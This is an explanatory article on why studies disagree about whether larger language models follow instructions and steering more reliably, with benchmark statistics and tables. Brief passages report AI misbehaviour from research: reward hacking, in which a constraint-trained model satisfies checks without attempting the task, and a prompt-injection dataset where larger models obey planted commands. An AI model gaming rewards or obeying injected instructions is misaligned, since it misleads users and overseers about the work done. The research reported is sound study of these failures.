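# Why studies disagree on whether larger language models are easier to steer

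## What model scale and steerability mean, and which findings conflict

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model's size, or scale, usually means its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Published comparisons cover models with a few hundred million to several hundred billion parameters. Steerability is how reliably a deliberate input or intervention moves a model's behaviour to a chosen target. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer who needs an assistant to follow its rules would like to know whether a larger model does so more reliably. Some studies report that larger models follow instructions and hold assigned roles better, while others report no trend or the opposite one.

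A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Because it continues text, a base model may answer a question and then write a new question itself. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy (agreement with the user at the expense of the truth) through the stages of training, had to filter out these invented questions. It also gave base models a plain question-and-answer text to complete instead of the usual chat format.

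Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Typically the developer first trains the model on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then trains it to produce responses that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Some developers add reasoning training, which teaches the model to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Application developers steer the finished model mostly through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the user's first message.

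A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation, such as Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Families are a natural place to look for an effect of size because the developer and broad design stay the same, but comparisons within them are not fully controlled. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) counts the final model from each vendor's own pipeline as the instruction-tuned version, and only one of its six families, OLMo 2, offers base, intermediate and final versions at matched sizes.

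### Parameters, training compute and reasoning

Even the parameter count is somewhat ambiguous. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so they have a total count and a much smaller active count. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) classed Mixtral 8x7B as a 13-billion-parameter model based on its active count, though its total is several times larger.

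Many papers mean something else by scale, namely training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that text-prediction training consumed. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, describe a model with 1 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens. The formula gives $6 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \times 10^{10} = 2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.24 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is $10^{21}$ operations), and they list 0.2. Compute and size can come apart completely. In the same paper DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and 546 zettaFLOPs of training, while DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 563 zettaFLOPs. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and, by the formula, roughly four times the training text. Which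 of the two is "larger" depends on the axis of the graph.

Studies of scale need not be measuring parameter count alone. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference for the claim that larger models can perform worse, defines a larger model in a footnote as one with more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. Comparing model families by compute can also mislead, according to the paper, since families differ in their ratio of parameters to training data.

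Scale can also refer to the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers, usually called test-time compute, which leaves the parameters unchanged. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored about 7 percentage points higher than the 4-billion version on a hard instruction-following benchmark, while switching reasoning on in the 27-billion version raised its score by about 15 points. A comparison between a small model without reasoning and a large one with it could therefore attribute to size a gain that comes mostly from reasoning. More reasoning does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer.

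### What counts as steering

"Steering" covers at least four different tests, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a school sets up a maths tutor with a system prompt that tells the model to ask questions, never give the answer, and keep every reply under fifty words. A student is trying to add 1/2 and 1/3.

The fifty-word limit is a stated constraint that a short program can check. Benchmarks such as IFEval and IFBench consist of constraints like this one and are usually scored by instruction adherence, the share of stated instructions that a response satisfies. Researchers also test several instructions at once. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), accuracy on three behaviours requested in ordinary words rose from 52.1% in an 8-billion-parameter model to 61.4% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

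A tutor who asks questions is a persona, and the test of steering a model into a persona is whether the model keeps it over a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) uses as its motivating case a Socratic tutor, whose teaching value depends on the model keeping the role for the whole session. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as gradually moving away from the personality the provider specified, and cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

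Now the student writes, "I'm sure it's 2/5, my teacher told me so." Studies of sycophancy measure whether the model gives in to this kind of pressure. Whether high steerability is bad here depends on who is steering. If the model agrees with 2/5, the student can steer it easily, but the school will struggle to keep it on the correct answer. De Marez and colleagues score this as a flip, meaning that the model favours the true answer under a neutral prompt and the false one under pressure.

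Activation steering uses no words at all. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, follows the common recipe: run the model on prompts that have the target property and on prompts that lack it, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract. The difference is a steering vector,

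$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{non-target}}$$

and the experimenter adds it, often multiplied by a strength factor, to the activations while the model runs on new text. For the tutor, one might build a vector from replies that ask questions and replies that explain. Strength has a price. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a larger factor tends to bring out more of the target concept but, past a certain range, noticeably damages instruction following and fluency.

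The same tutor could pass some of these tests and fail others. It might keep every reply to forty words for an hour but still shift from asking to explaining by the twentieth exchange. If a student said the sum was 2/5, it might reply, "No, it's 5/6." A sycophancy test would count that as a success, even though the reply breaks the school's central rule. With a strong questioning vector added, the tutor might ask a question in every reply, even when the student says goodbye, and exceed the word limit. A finding that larger models are "more steerable" on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

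### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known evidence that size can hurt performance came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for datasets on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, asked for at least 300 examples per task and checked entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of the public models. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave third prizes to 11, but no entry qualified for a second or grand prize. The winning tasks are easy for people. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning dataset.

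The organisers proposed four causes, and the one most relevant to steering is a preference for memorised text over instructions in the prompt. They reasoned that larger models rely more on information stored in their weights during training when it conflicts with the prompt. Four of the eleven datasets fall into this category. One asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow"; larger models more often prefer "fonder". Another redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. A third asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, and performance on it declined more steeply with size in two model series with extra training toward helpful responses. The other proposed causes were imitation of bad reasoning in the training text, an easier "distractor" task within the real one, and worked examples that are correct but misleading.

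Prompt Injection, the fourth dataset in the memorised-text group, is an odd fit for that label. The model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The smallest models cannot do this, but models trained with about $10^{21}$ operations can. Beyond that point scores fall again, because the models get better at following instructions and start to obey the planted commands instead of the original one.

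Wei and colleagues then ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six (a U-shape), and improved on one. They speculate that medium-sized models are misled by a distractor, a tempting wrong answer. Asked "A beagle is not a type of ___?" with "dog" and "pigeon" as options, a small model would guess, while a medium one would link beagle to dog, miss the "not", and answer wrongly fairly consistently. A larger model would be able to handle the negation. With one worked example in the prompt, the four tasks that had worsened with size became U-shaped or flat.

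The recovery is easy to overstate. PaLM contributed only four sizes, so a rise at the largest is enough for a task to be labelled U-shaped, and on several of these tasks the 540-billion-parameter model still scored close to or below the 1-billion one. The memorised-text group seems to have recovered least. Redefinition and Prompt Injection still showed inverse scaling on PaLM, and McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on the "heavy" task. However, most of the contest's models were base models, and ten of the eleven tasks were scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options. These conditions differ considerably from those of an instruction-tuned assistant writing freely under a system prompt.

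Studies continue to report inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found 115 problems that show this pattern in samples from five standard benchmarks, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks on which larger vision-language models did worse in at least three of four families. Both papers measure whether models answer correctly rather than whether they follow instructions, but they illustrate how an average score can rise with model size while scores on a minority of items fall. Schellaert and colleagues made the same argument earlier in the proceedings of the *Workshop on the Scaling Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024), using a synthetic benchmark whose two halves scale differently and whose mean score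 does not predict the score on either half.

### The conflicting results

Recent studies of steering itself disagree just as much, most openly about activation steering. Billa reports that steering improves with model size but that the gains level off. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering becomes less effective in larger models, and *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also reports better results with the smaller model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports no detectable trend, while *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to a threshold.

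| Study | Sizes | Target of steering | Result as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Up to 280B, ordered by compute | Prompted tasks with built-in traps | Worse on 11 prize-winning datasets |
| Wei and colleagues | 1B–540B | The same 11 datasets | Worse on 4, U-shaped on 6, better on 1 |
| *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* | 8B–14B | Three stated behaviours at once | Better |
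| Xu and colleagues | 4B–27B | Constraints spread over a conversation | Slightly better |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 4B–49B, plus Gemini | Assigned persona in long dialogues | Better |
| Choi and colleagues | 7B–405B, plus GPT models | Stable identity, no persona assigned | Worse |
| De Marez and colleagues | 0.3B–32B | Resistance to pressure toward a false answer | Better if instruction-tuned; flat flip rate in base models |
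| Billa | 0.16B–6.9B | Activations, simple concepts | Better up to 2.8B, then flat |
| *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* | Three Llama 2 models | Activations, refusal | Worse |
| *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* | 7B and 32B | Activations, generated training examples | Worse in 14 of 16 set-ups |
| *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* | Qwen3 up to 14B | Activations, concepts | No detectable trend |
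| *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | From 0.27B to at least 27B | Activations, choice of tool | Uneven below 4B, works from 4B up |

Few of these rows directly contradict each other. The apparent conflict between the two persona studies is not direct, because Choi and colleagues gave their models no persona in the size comparison, so the drift they found was not from an assigned role. Billa's largest model is about the size of the smaller of the two models that *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* compares, so both results could be true.

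Studies can disagree even when they examine the same behaviour. In their review of earlier work on factual sycophancy, De Marez and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models are harder to sway, one in which larger Llama 2 chat models are easier to sway, and one that found no clear correlation. They conclude that the set-ups differ too much to compare the findings directly.

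## How very easy and very hard benchmarks hide the effect of size

Some studies could not have found an effect of size because almost every model passed their test or almost every model failed it. A ceiling effect, or saturation, occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that real differences between models barely show. The same problem near zero is called a floor effect. Both occur in benchmarks of instruction following.

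### How IFEval works

IFEval is the most popular benchmark of whether models follow precise instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines an ordinary request, such as a blog post about sleeping well, with one or more instructions that a short program can check. Of the 25 types of instruction, some set a length (at least 400 words, exactly four paragraphs), others set a format, such as JSON or a title in double angle brackets, and a few ban commas or capital letters. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random instructions to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand. The programs check only the added instructions, so a dull or inaccurate blog post passes if it follows them.

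Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, which produces some false failures. For example, if the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting asterisks break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the response: the original, and versions without the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. This can produce false passes, because deleting a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

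Either method can count the prompts for which the response followed every instruction, or count the individual instructions followed, so there are four scores. In 2023, GPT-4 scored between 76.9% and 85.4% across the four, and Google's PaLM 2 S scored between 43.1% and 59.1%. The gap was 34 points on the harshest score and 26 on the most lenient. Zhou and colleagues warned that the models were not directly comparable because they differed greatly in number of parameters.

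Later papers report different IFEval scores. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the two strict scores, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives the average of all four. Someone who collects IFEval scores from different papers to look for a trend with model size may be mixing measures that differ by more than the trend.

### The arithmetic of ceilings and floors

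Percentage points are a misleading unit near either end of the scale. Statisticians often use the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, and take their logarithm, which they call the logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A gain of one logit multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.72$, whatever the starting point. Suppose a larger model is better than a smaller one by this much. If the smaller model scores 50%, its odds are 1, so the larger model's odds are 2.72 and it scores 73%. If the smaller model scores 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 24.5 and the larger model scores 96%. If the smaller model scores 2%, the larger one scores 5%. The same improvement therefore appears as 23, 6 or 3 points. Extra parameters may not add a constant number of logits, but this is a more sensible default than a constant number of percentage points, which would eventually push a score past 100%.

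Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of prompts. The standard error of a score of 90% on 541 prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{541}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. The error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.8 points, and by the usual standard a gap has to be roughly twice its error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Near 90%, then, IFEval can separate two sizes that score about 3.6 points apart. Even a true gap of 3.6 points would pass this threshold only about half the time.

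The table below applies this to a more modest improvement of half a logit, again with 541 prompts.

| Smaller model | Larger model, half a logit better | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Near the ceiling, the gap between two models' scores shrinks faster than the random error does. An improvement that is obvious at 50% is borderline at 90% and invisible at 95%. Researchers can recover some precision by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. If one model passes and the other fails on 5% of all prompts, and the reverse happens on 3%, this comparison reduces the error of the 2-point gap from about 1.7 points to 1.2. It requires the results for each prompt, which a table of total scores does not contain.

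By 2025, many IFEval scores were high enough that the benchmark could hide the effect of size. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) remark in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that the benchmark saturated quickly and that many leading models score above 80% with as few as 2 billion parameters. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, scored 95.9% when Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. The 16-point gap between a 2-billion-parameter model at 80% and GPT-5 is larger than it looks, because it equals about 1.8 logits, enough to raise a score of 30% to more than 70%.

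The highest practical score was also somewhat below 100%. Dong and colleagues corrected 49 of the 541 prompts before running their tests. Most corrections were minor, such as adding "in English" to a request for capital letters. But in five cases the prompt contradicted the program that checked it, and in six the instructions were incompatible, such as repeating a sentence that contained commas while avoiding commas. A model that followed the instructions exactly would therefore probably lose about 2% on the original test.

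A ceiling cannot explain every flat result. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives average IFEval scores of 48.5 for its model in the 7-billion-parameter class and 48.7 for the one in the 13-to-20-billion class. These scores are in the middle of the scale, where an improvement of half a logit would have added about 12 points. A large improvement would therefore have been visible, though one of 4 or 5 points could have gone unnoticed.

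### IFBench and training on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether high IFEval scores reflect a general skill. It uses 58 types of constraint that IFEval does not contain. They collected some from people who use language models, wrote others themselves, and kept only those that a Python function could check. They attached one or two constraints to real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each request and its constraints made sense together. The benchmark has 300 prompts in seven categories, including counting, word choice, sentence structure and copying text from the prompt. For example, one constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence.

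When the benchmark was released in July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 apparently scored above 50%. Some of Pyatkin and colleagues' own specially trained models passed that mark, and o3 is the only leading model they name as ahead of their models. These scores are too old to indicate how current models would do.

Scores between 25% and 50% leave far more room for an effect of size to appear. With 300 prompts, the random error is larger than on IFEval, at nearly 3 points for a score of 50%, but the effect is still easier to detect. A half-logit improvement from 30% is about 11 points, or 2.9 times its standard error, compared with 2.2 times for a half-logit improvement from 90% on IFEval.

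Pyatkin and colleagues also showed how much an IFEval score can change while model size stays fixed. They further trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on requests with one or several constraints each, using programs like those that score the benchmark to compute the reward. The constraints came from the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types that overlap with neither benchmark. The specially trained version scored 92.2% on IFEval, compared with 82.4% for the released version of Tülu 3.

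The training started from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and the comparison with that checkpoint is the cleaner one:

| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Before constraint training | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

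The gain seems much larger on IFBench than on IFEval, 19 points against 11. In logits, it is slightly larger on IFEval, 1.0 against 0.9. Most of the apparent difference in points comes from where the two benchmarks' scores lie on the scale.

The model's answers got worse in other respects. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about a third, although its mathematics and general knowledge scores changed little. When GPT-4.1 graded how well the responses answered the request with the constraint removed, it rated the model from before the training higher. In the most extreme example, a model was given a word problem about the price of flowers, with instructions to include certain keywords and highlight some sections. It repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. IFEval-style scoring cannot penalise this. Pyatkin and colleagues recovered most of the quality by adding a second reward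 for generally good answers. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6, but the model then scored only 86.1% on IFEval and only 30% on IFBench.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *LIFT* that training on the 29 new constraints often leads to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task. A small model with a very high IFEval score may therefore have been trained intensively on constraints, and comparing it with a larger model that was not would give the wrong effect of size.

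### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between IFEval and IFBench to overfitting. They argue that developers train on the 25 known constraint types and that the skill does not carry over to new ones. They have some direct evidence. Developers openly generate training data from IFEval's list, as Nvidia's technical report for Nemotron-4 describes. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a model on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's own range, so it had probably learned something narrower than how to obey a limit.

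But many of the new constraints are also just harder. One requires every word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Others require ten palindromes of at least five letters, or alternation between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. Pyatkin and colleagues say they deliberately included challenging constraints, and several of them depend on counting, which is a separate ability. Even after direct training on dozens of constraint types, the Tülu model passed only 48% of the IFBench constraints about words and 37% of those about sentences, but at least 89% in each of four IFEval categories.

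GPT-4's original score also suggests that IFBench is harder than IFEval. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval in November 2023, the month Zhou and colleagues published the benchmark, so its developer could not have trained on the published constraint list. Yet GPT-4.1, a much later model from the same company, scored below 50% on IFBench. Overfitting to IFEval cannot explain a gap this large. Difficulty probably accounts for a large part of it, and overfitting adds to it for models that trained heavily on the old constraints. To separate the two effects, researchers would need new constraints that are as difficult as the old ones, which they could identify by running both sets on models older than IFEval.

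If small models owe more of their IFEval score to training on its constraints, IFEval makes them look closer to large models than they are. If all models benefited equally from that training, the only problem is the ceiling on scores. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test one family at several sizes on IFBench, but they ran five open models on difficult training prompts with up to five constraints each. Llama 3 8B satisfied every constraint in 6% of cases, Yi 34B in 10%, Tülu 3 70B in 15%, Qwen 72B in 26% and Llama 3.1 405B in 21%. The smallest model did worst, but the largest did not do best, and the models' training differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to size.

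### IFEval++

Dong and colleagues made IFEval harder without adding new types of constraint. For each of the 541 prompts, they used a language model to write nine variants. Three reword the prompt, three add an instruction that the scoring ignores, and three change a detail of the constraint or the task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

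The results by size are clearest for Qwen3, where scores for three sizes are available:

| Model | IFEval | IFEval++ (all ten prompts) | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 1.86 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the relative drop, which was 61.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 18.3% for GPT-5. By that measure, small models look much less reliable than their IFEval scores suggest. But the last column shows that the stricter test lowered the odds of success by almost the same factor for models from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and by slightly more for GPT-5. So IFEval++ may mostly be lowering every model's score into a range where existing differences are easier to see.

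The difference between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models is easier to detect on IFEval++ than on IFEval. They are 2.4 points apart on IFEval, only slightly more than the standard error of the gap, and 6.3 points apart on IFEval++, about twice the standard error. A researcher with only the IFEval scores might have reported that size made no difference, while one with the IFEval++ scores could have reported a small improvement. Yet the larger model's underlying advantage is about the same on both benchmarks, 0.20 logits on IFEval and 0.26 on IFEval++. It is also small compared with the full logit that Pyatkin and colleagues gained by training an 8-billion-parameter model on constraints.

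Failures tend to cluster in the same groups of prompts. If Qwen3-8B had an independent 87.6% chance of passing each of the ten prompts in a group, it would pass all ten 27% of the time, but it passed all ten 59% of the time. Rewording alone did little harm. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of groups, compared with about 80% for the original and three variants of either of the other kinds. The type of constraint mattered more. Across six strong models, the average score for writing the whole reply in capital letters fell from 79.7% on single prompts to 38.7% on groups of ten, while the score for including a title barely changed.

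Larger models generally did better on IFEval++, but Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-32B there despite scoring lower on IFEval. Dong and colleagues infer from this that size stops mattering beyond a certain point, though one reversed pair is weak evidence. Models of the same size could also differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1% and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.0%, a gap more than twice as wide as the one between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

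### Too many rules at once

A benchmark can also be so hard that no model passes. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint without peer review, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once. Five of the rules were always the same, including a word-count range, an exact first word and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. Eliav varied the layout of the rules and their position in the prompt, and collected 160 essays from each model at each number of rules. An essay counted as perfect only if it obeyed every rule.

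| Share of perfect essays | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the rate falls to zero for every model by 80 rules, which is very nearly right. At 80 rules, Gemini wrote three perfect essays out of 160 and Qwen 27B wrote one. From 120 rules on, none of the five models wrote any.

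The two Claude models show both effects in a single experiment. Sonnet leads Haiku by 9 points with 10 rules, 16 with 20 and 12 with 40, but has no lead with 80, where scores hit the floor. In logits, its lead is fairly steady at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.8 with 10, 20 and 40 rules. Someone who tested only with 80 rules would conclude that the two models follow instructions equally well.

Only the two Qwen models have known sizes. The larger one leads by 14 points with 10 rules but by less than 1 point with 40. Its lead in logits also shrinks, from 0.6 to 0.1, so the floor does not fully explain the narrowing. Eliav identifies these models only as Qwen 27B and Qwen 35B, and they may differ in more than size.

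All-or-nothing scoring is part of the problem. If a model obeys each rule with probability $q$, and its failures are independent, it obeys all $N$ rules with probability $q^N$. With 80 rules, a model that obeys 95% of them would write a perfect essay 1.7% of the time, and one that obeys 90% would write one 0.02% of the time. The first model makes half as many mistakes, but in 160 essays it would write two or three perfect ones, and the second would almost certainly write none.

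On very hard benchmarks, the share of rules obeyed is more informative than the share of perfect essays. With 160 rules, when no model wrote a perfect essay, Eliav could still measure that moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message lowered Gemini's share of rules obeyed by 8.7 points and raised Haiku's by 6.6. But the five fixed rules are harder than the rest and make up half of a list of 10 but only 3% of a list of 160, so this measure works for comparing models on the same list, not for comparing lists of different lengths.

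A test can fail to separate large models from small ones even when scores fall in the middle of the scale. Goldstein and colleagues had 17 models draft documents under two kinds of instruction. In the sectioned version, each constraint applied to one part of an outline. The flat version had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole document, as in IFEval. On the sectioned tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 and GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model that they count among the smaller ones, scored 0.59. On the flat tasks, both scored 0.71. A ceiling or floor cannot explain that tie, and the number of constraints cannot explain GPT-5.5's lower score, because the flat tasks had far fewer of them.

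## Why single-turn and multi-turn tests give different answers

IFEval and IFBench score one reply to one message. A deployed assistant has to follow the same rule in its thirtieth reply, perhaps after two changes of subject, and a good first reply is weak evidence that it will. Researchers have built conversation tests to check this, but larger models drifted more in one study and less in another.

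### What a conversation adds

Suppose a school tells a model to tutor maths by asking questions and never giving the answer. In a single-turn test, the model reads the school's rules and one message from a student. In a conversation, the student may add instructions, such as to use pizza examples from the third message on and to avoid decimals from the sixth. The model then has to combine rules from several places without being reminded of them.

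The text also gets longer. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of 102 rounds, the longest came to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. All of them fitted within the models' limits, so the input still included the persona description at the end, but only as a tiny share of the text. Changes of subject can matter too. If the student asks for a shortbread recipe, the ordinary helpful answer is out of character for a tutor who only asks questions.

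In a multi-turn test, the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a model acting as a tutor may be more likely to give away an answer if it has already given one away.

### Fixed and self-written histories

Whether a test captures this last effect depends on who writes the earlier replies. With a fixed history, researchers prepare the conversation in advance, often using a strong model as the assistant, and each tested model writes only the final reply. All models get the same input, so the comparison is controlled and inexpensive to run. With a self-written history, the tested model writes every reply. Its mistakes stay in the conversation and can lead to more mistakes, but models are harder to compare because their conversations diverge.

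A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the probability that a model follows its instructions after a reply that followed them, and $b$ the probability after a reply that broke them. If both stay constant, the share $s$ of good replies in a long conversation settles where

$$s = sa + (1-s)b, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

Suppose a small model has $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.40$, and a large one has $a = 0.92$ and $b = 0.70$. A test with a flawless fixed history measures only $a$ and shows a gap of 2 points. With self-written histories, the small model settles at 80% and the large one at 90%. If the large model were instead more likely to repeat its own mistakes, its $b$ would be lower, and it could score below the small model on self-written histories despite scoring slightly higher on the fixed one.

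### ComplexIF and the number of constraints

ComplexIF is a large recent test with a fixed history. To build it, Xu and colleagues took requests from three older benchmarks and used a language model to remove every formatting requirement, leaving only the topics. For each topic they drew one to three constraints from IFBench, using 54 of its 58 types. A model playing the user planned four to ten messages that asked only about content, and a further step rewrote the messages to include the constraints. The opening message always contains the first constraint, and any others come later. A program discarded any task in which this rewriting changed a number or a quoted phrase.

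A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then played the assistant, while the simulated user adapted its messages to the replies. At the end, the strong model wrote up to eight final replies, and Xu and colleagues kept the task only if at least one of them met every constraint. This filter removes contradictory instructions like those in IFEval. After balancing constraint types and conversation lengths, they had 1,245 tasks. A tested model reads the finished conversation up to the last user message and writes one reply, which passes only if it meets every constraint.

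In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted word. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks only for a more timeless version. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed the second, because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

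Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall pass rate of the 14 models, 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. Qwen3.5, with reasoning switched off, passed 14.8% of tasks at 4 billion parameters, 15.8% at 9 billion and 22.2% at 27 billion. Seven open models also took the single-turn IFBench test, so it is possible to compare the effect of size in the two settings directly:

| Pair | IFBench, single turn | ComplexIF, 4–10 turns |
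|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 27B | 28.3% and 44.0% (15.7 points, 0.69 logits) | 14.8% and 22.2% (7.4 points, 0.50 logits) |
| Gemma 4, 12B and 31B | 37.0% and 51.0% (14.0 points, 0.57 logits) | 23.5% and 27.5% (4.0 points, 0.21 logits) |

In percentage points, the larger model's lead is less than half as big in conversations as in single-turn tests. For Qwen3.5, much of that drop occurs because scores are lower on the scale in conversations, and the remaining difference of 0.19 logits is about the size of its random error. For Gemma 4, the difference is 0.36 logits, or 1.9 times its error. Size may therefore help less in conversations, but the evidence is weak because ComplexIF also has a different mix of constraints and often more of them per task.

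The number of constraints has a much clearer effect:

| Pass rate on ComplexIF | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | Share kept at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 26% |

Most models keep roughly a third of their single-constraint pass rate when they face three constraints, though the two Gemini models keep about half. When scores fall by the same proportion, the gaps between them shrink too. With one constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 40.7% and Qwen3 32B scores 16.4%, a lead of 24 points. If each kept exactly a third, they would score 13.6% and 5.5%, and the lead would be 8 points. The actual lead with three constraints is 11 points. In logits, the lead rises from 1.25 to 1.42, so the two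 models are no more alike than before.

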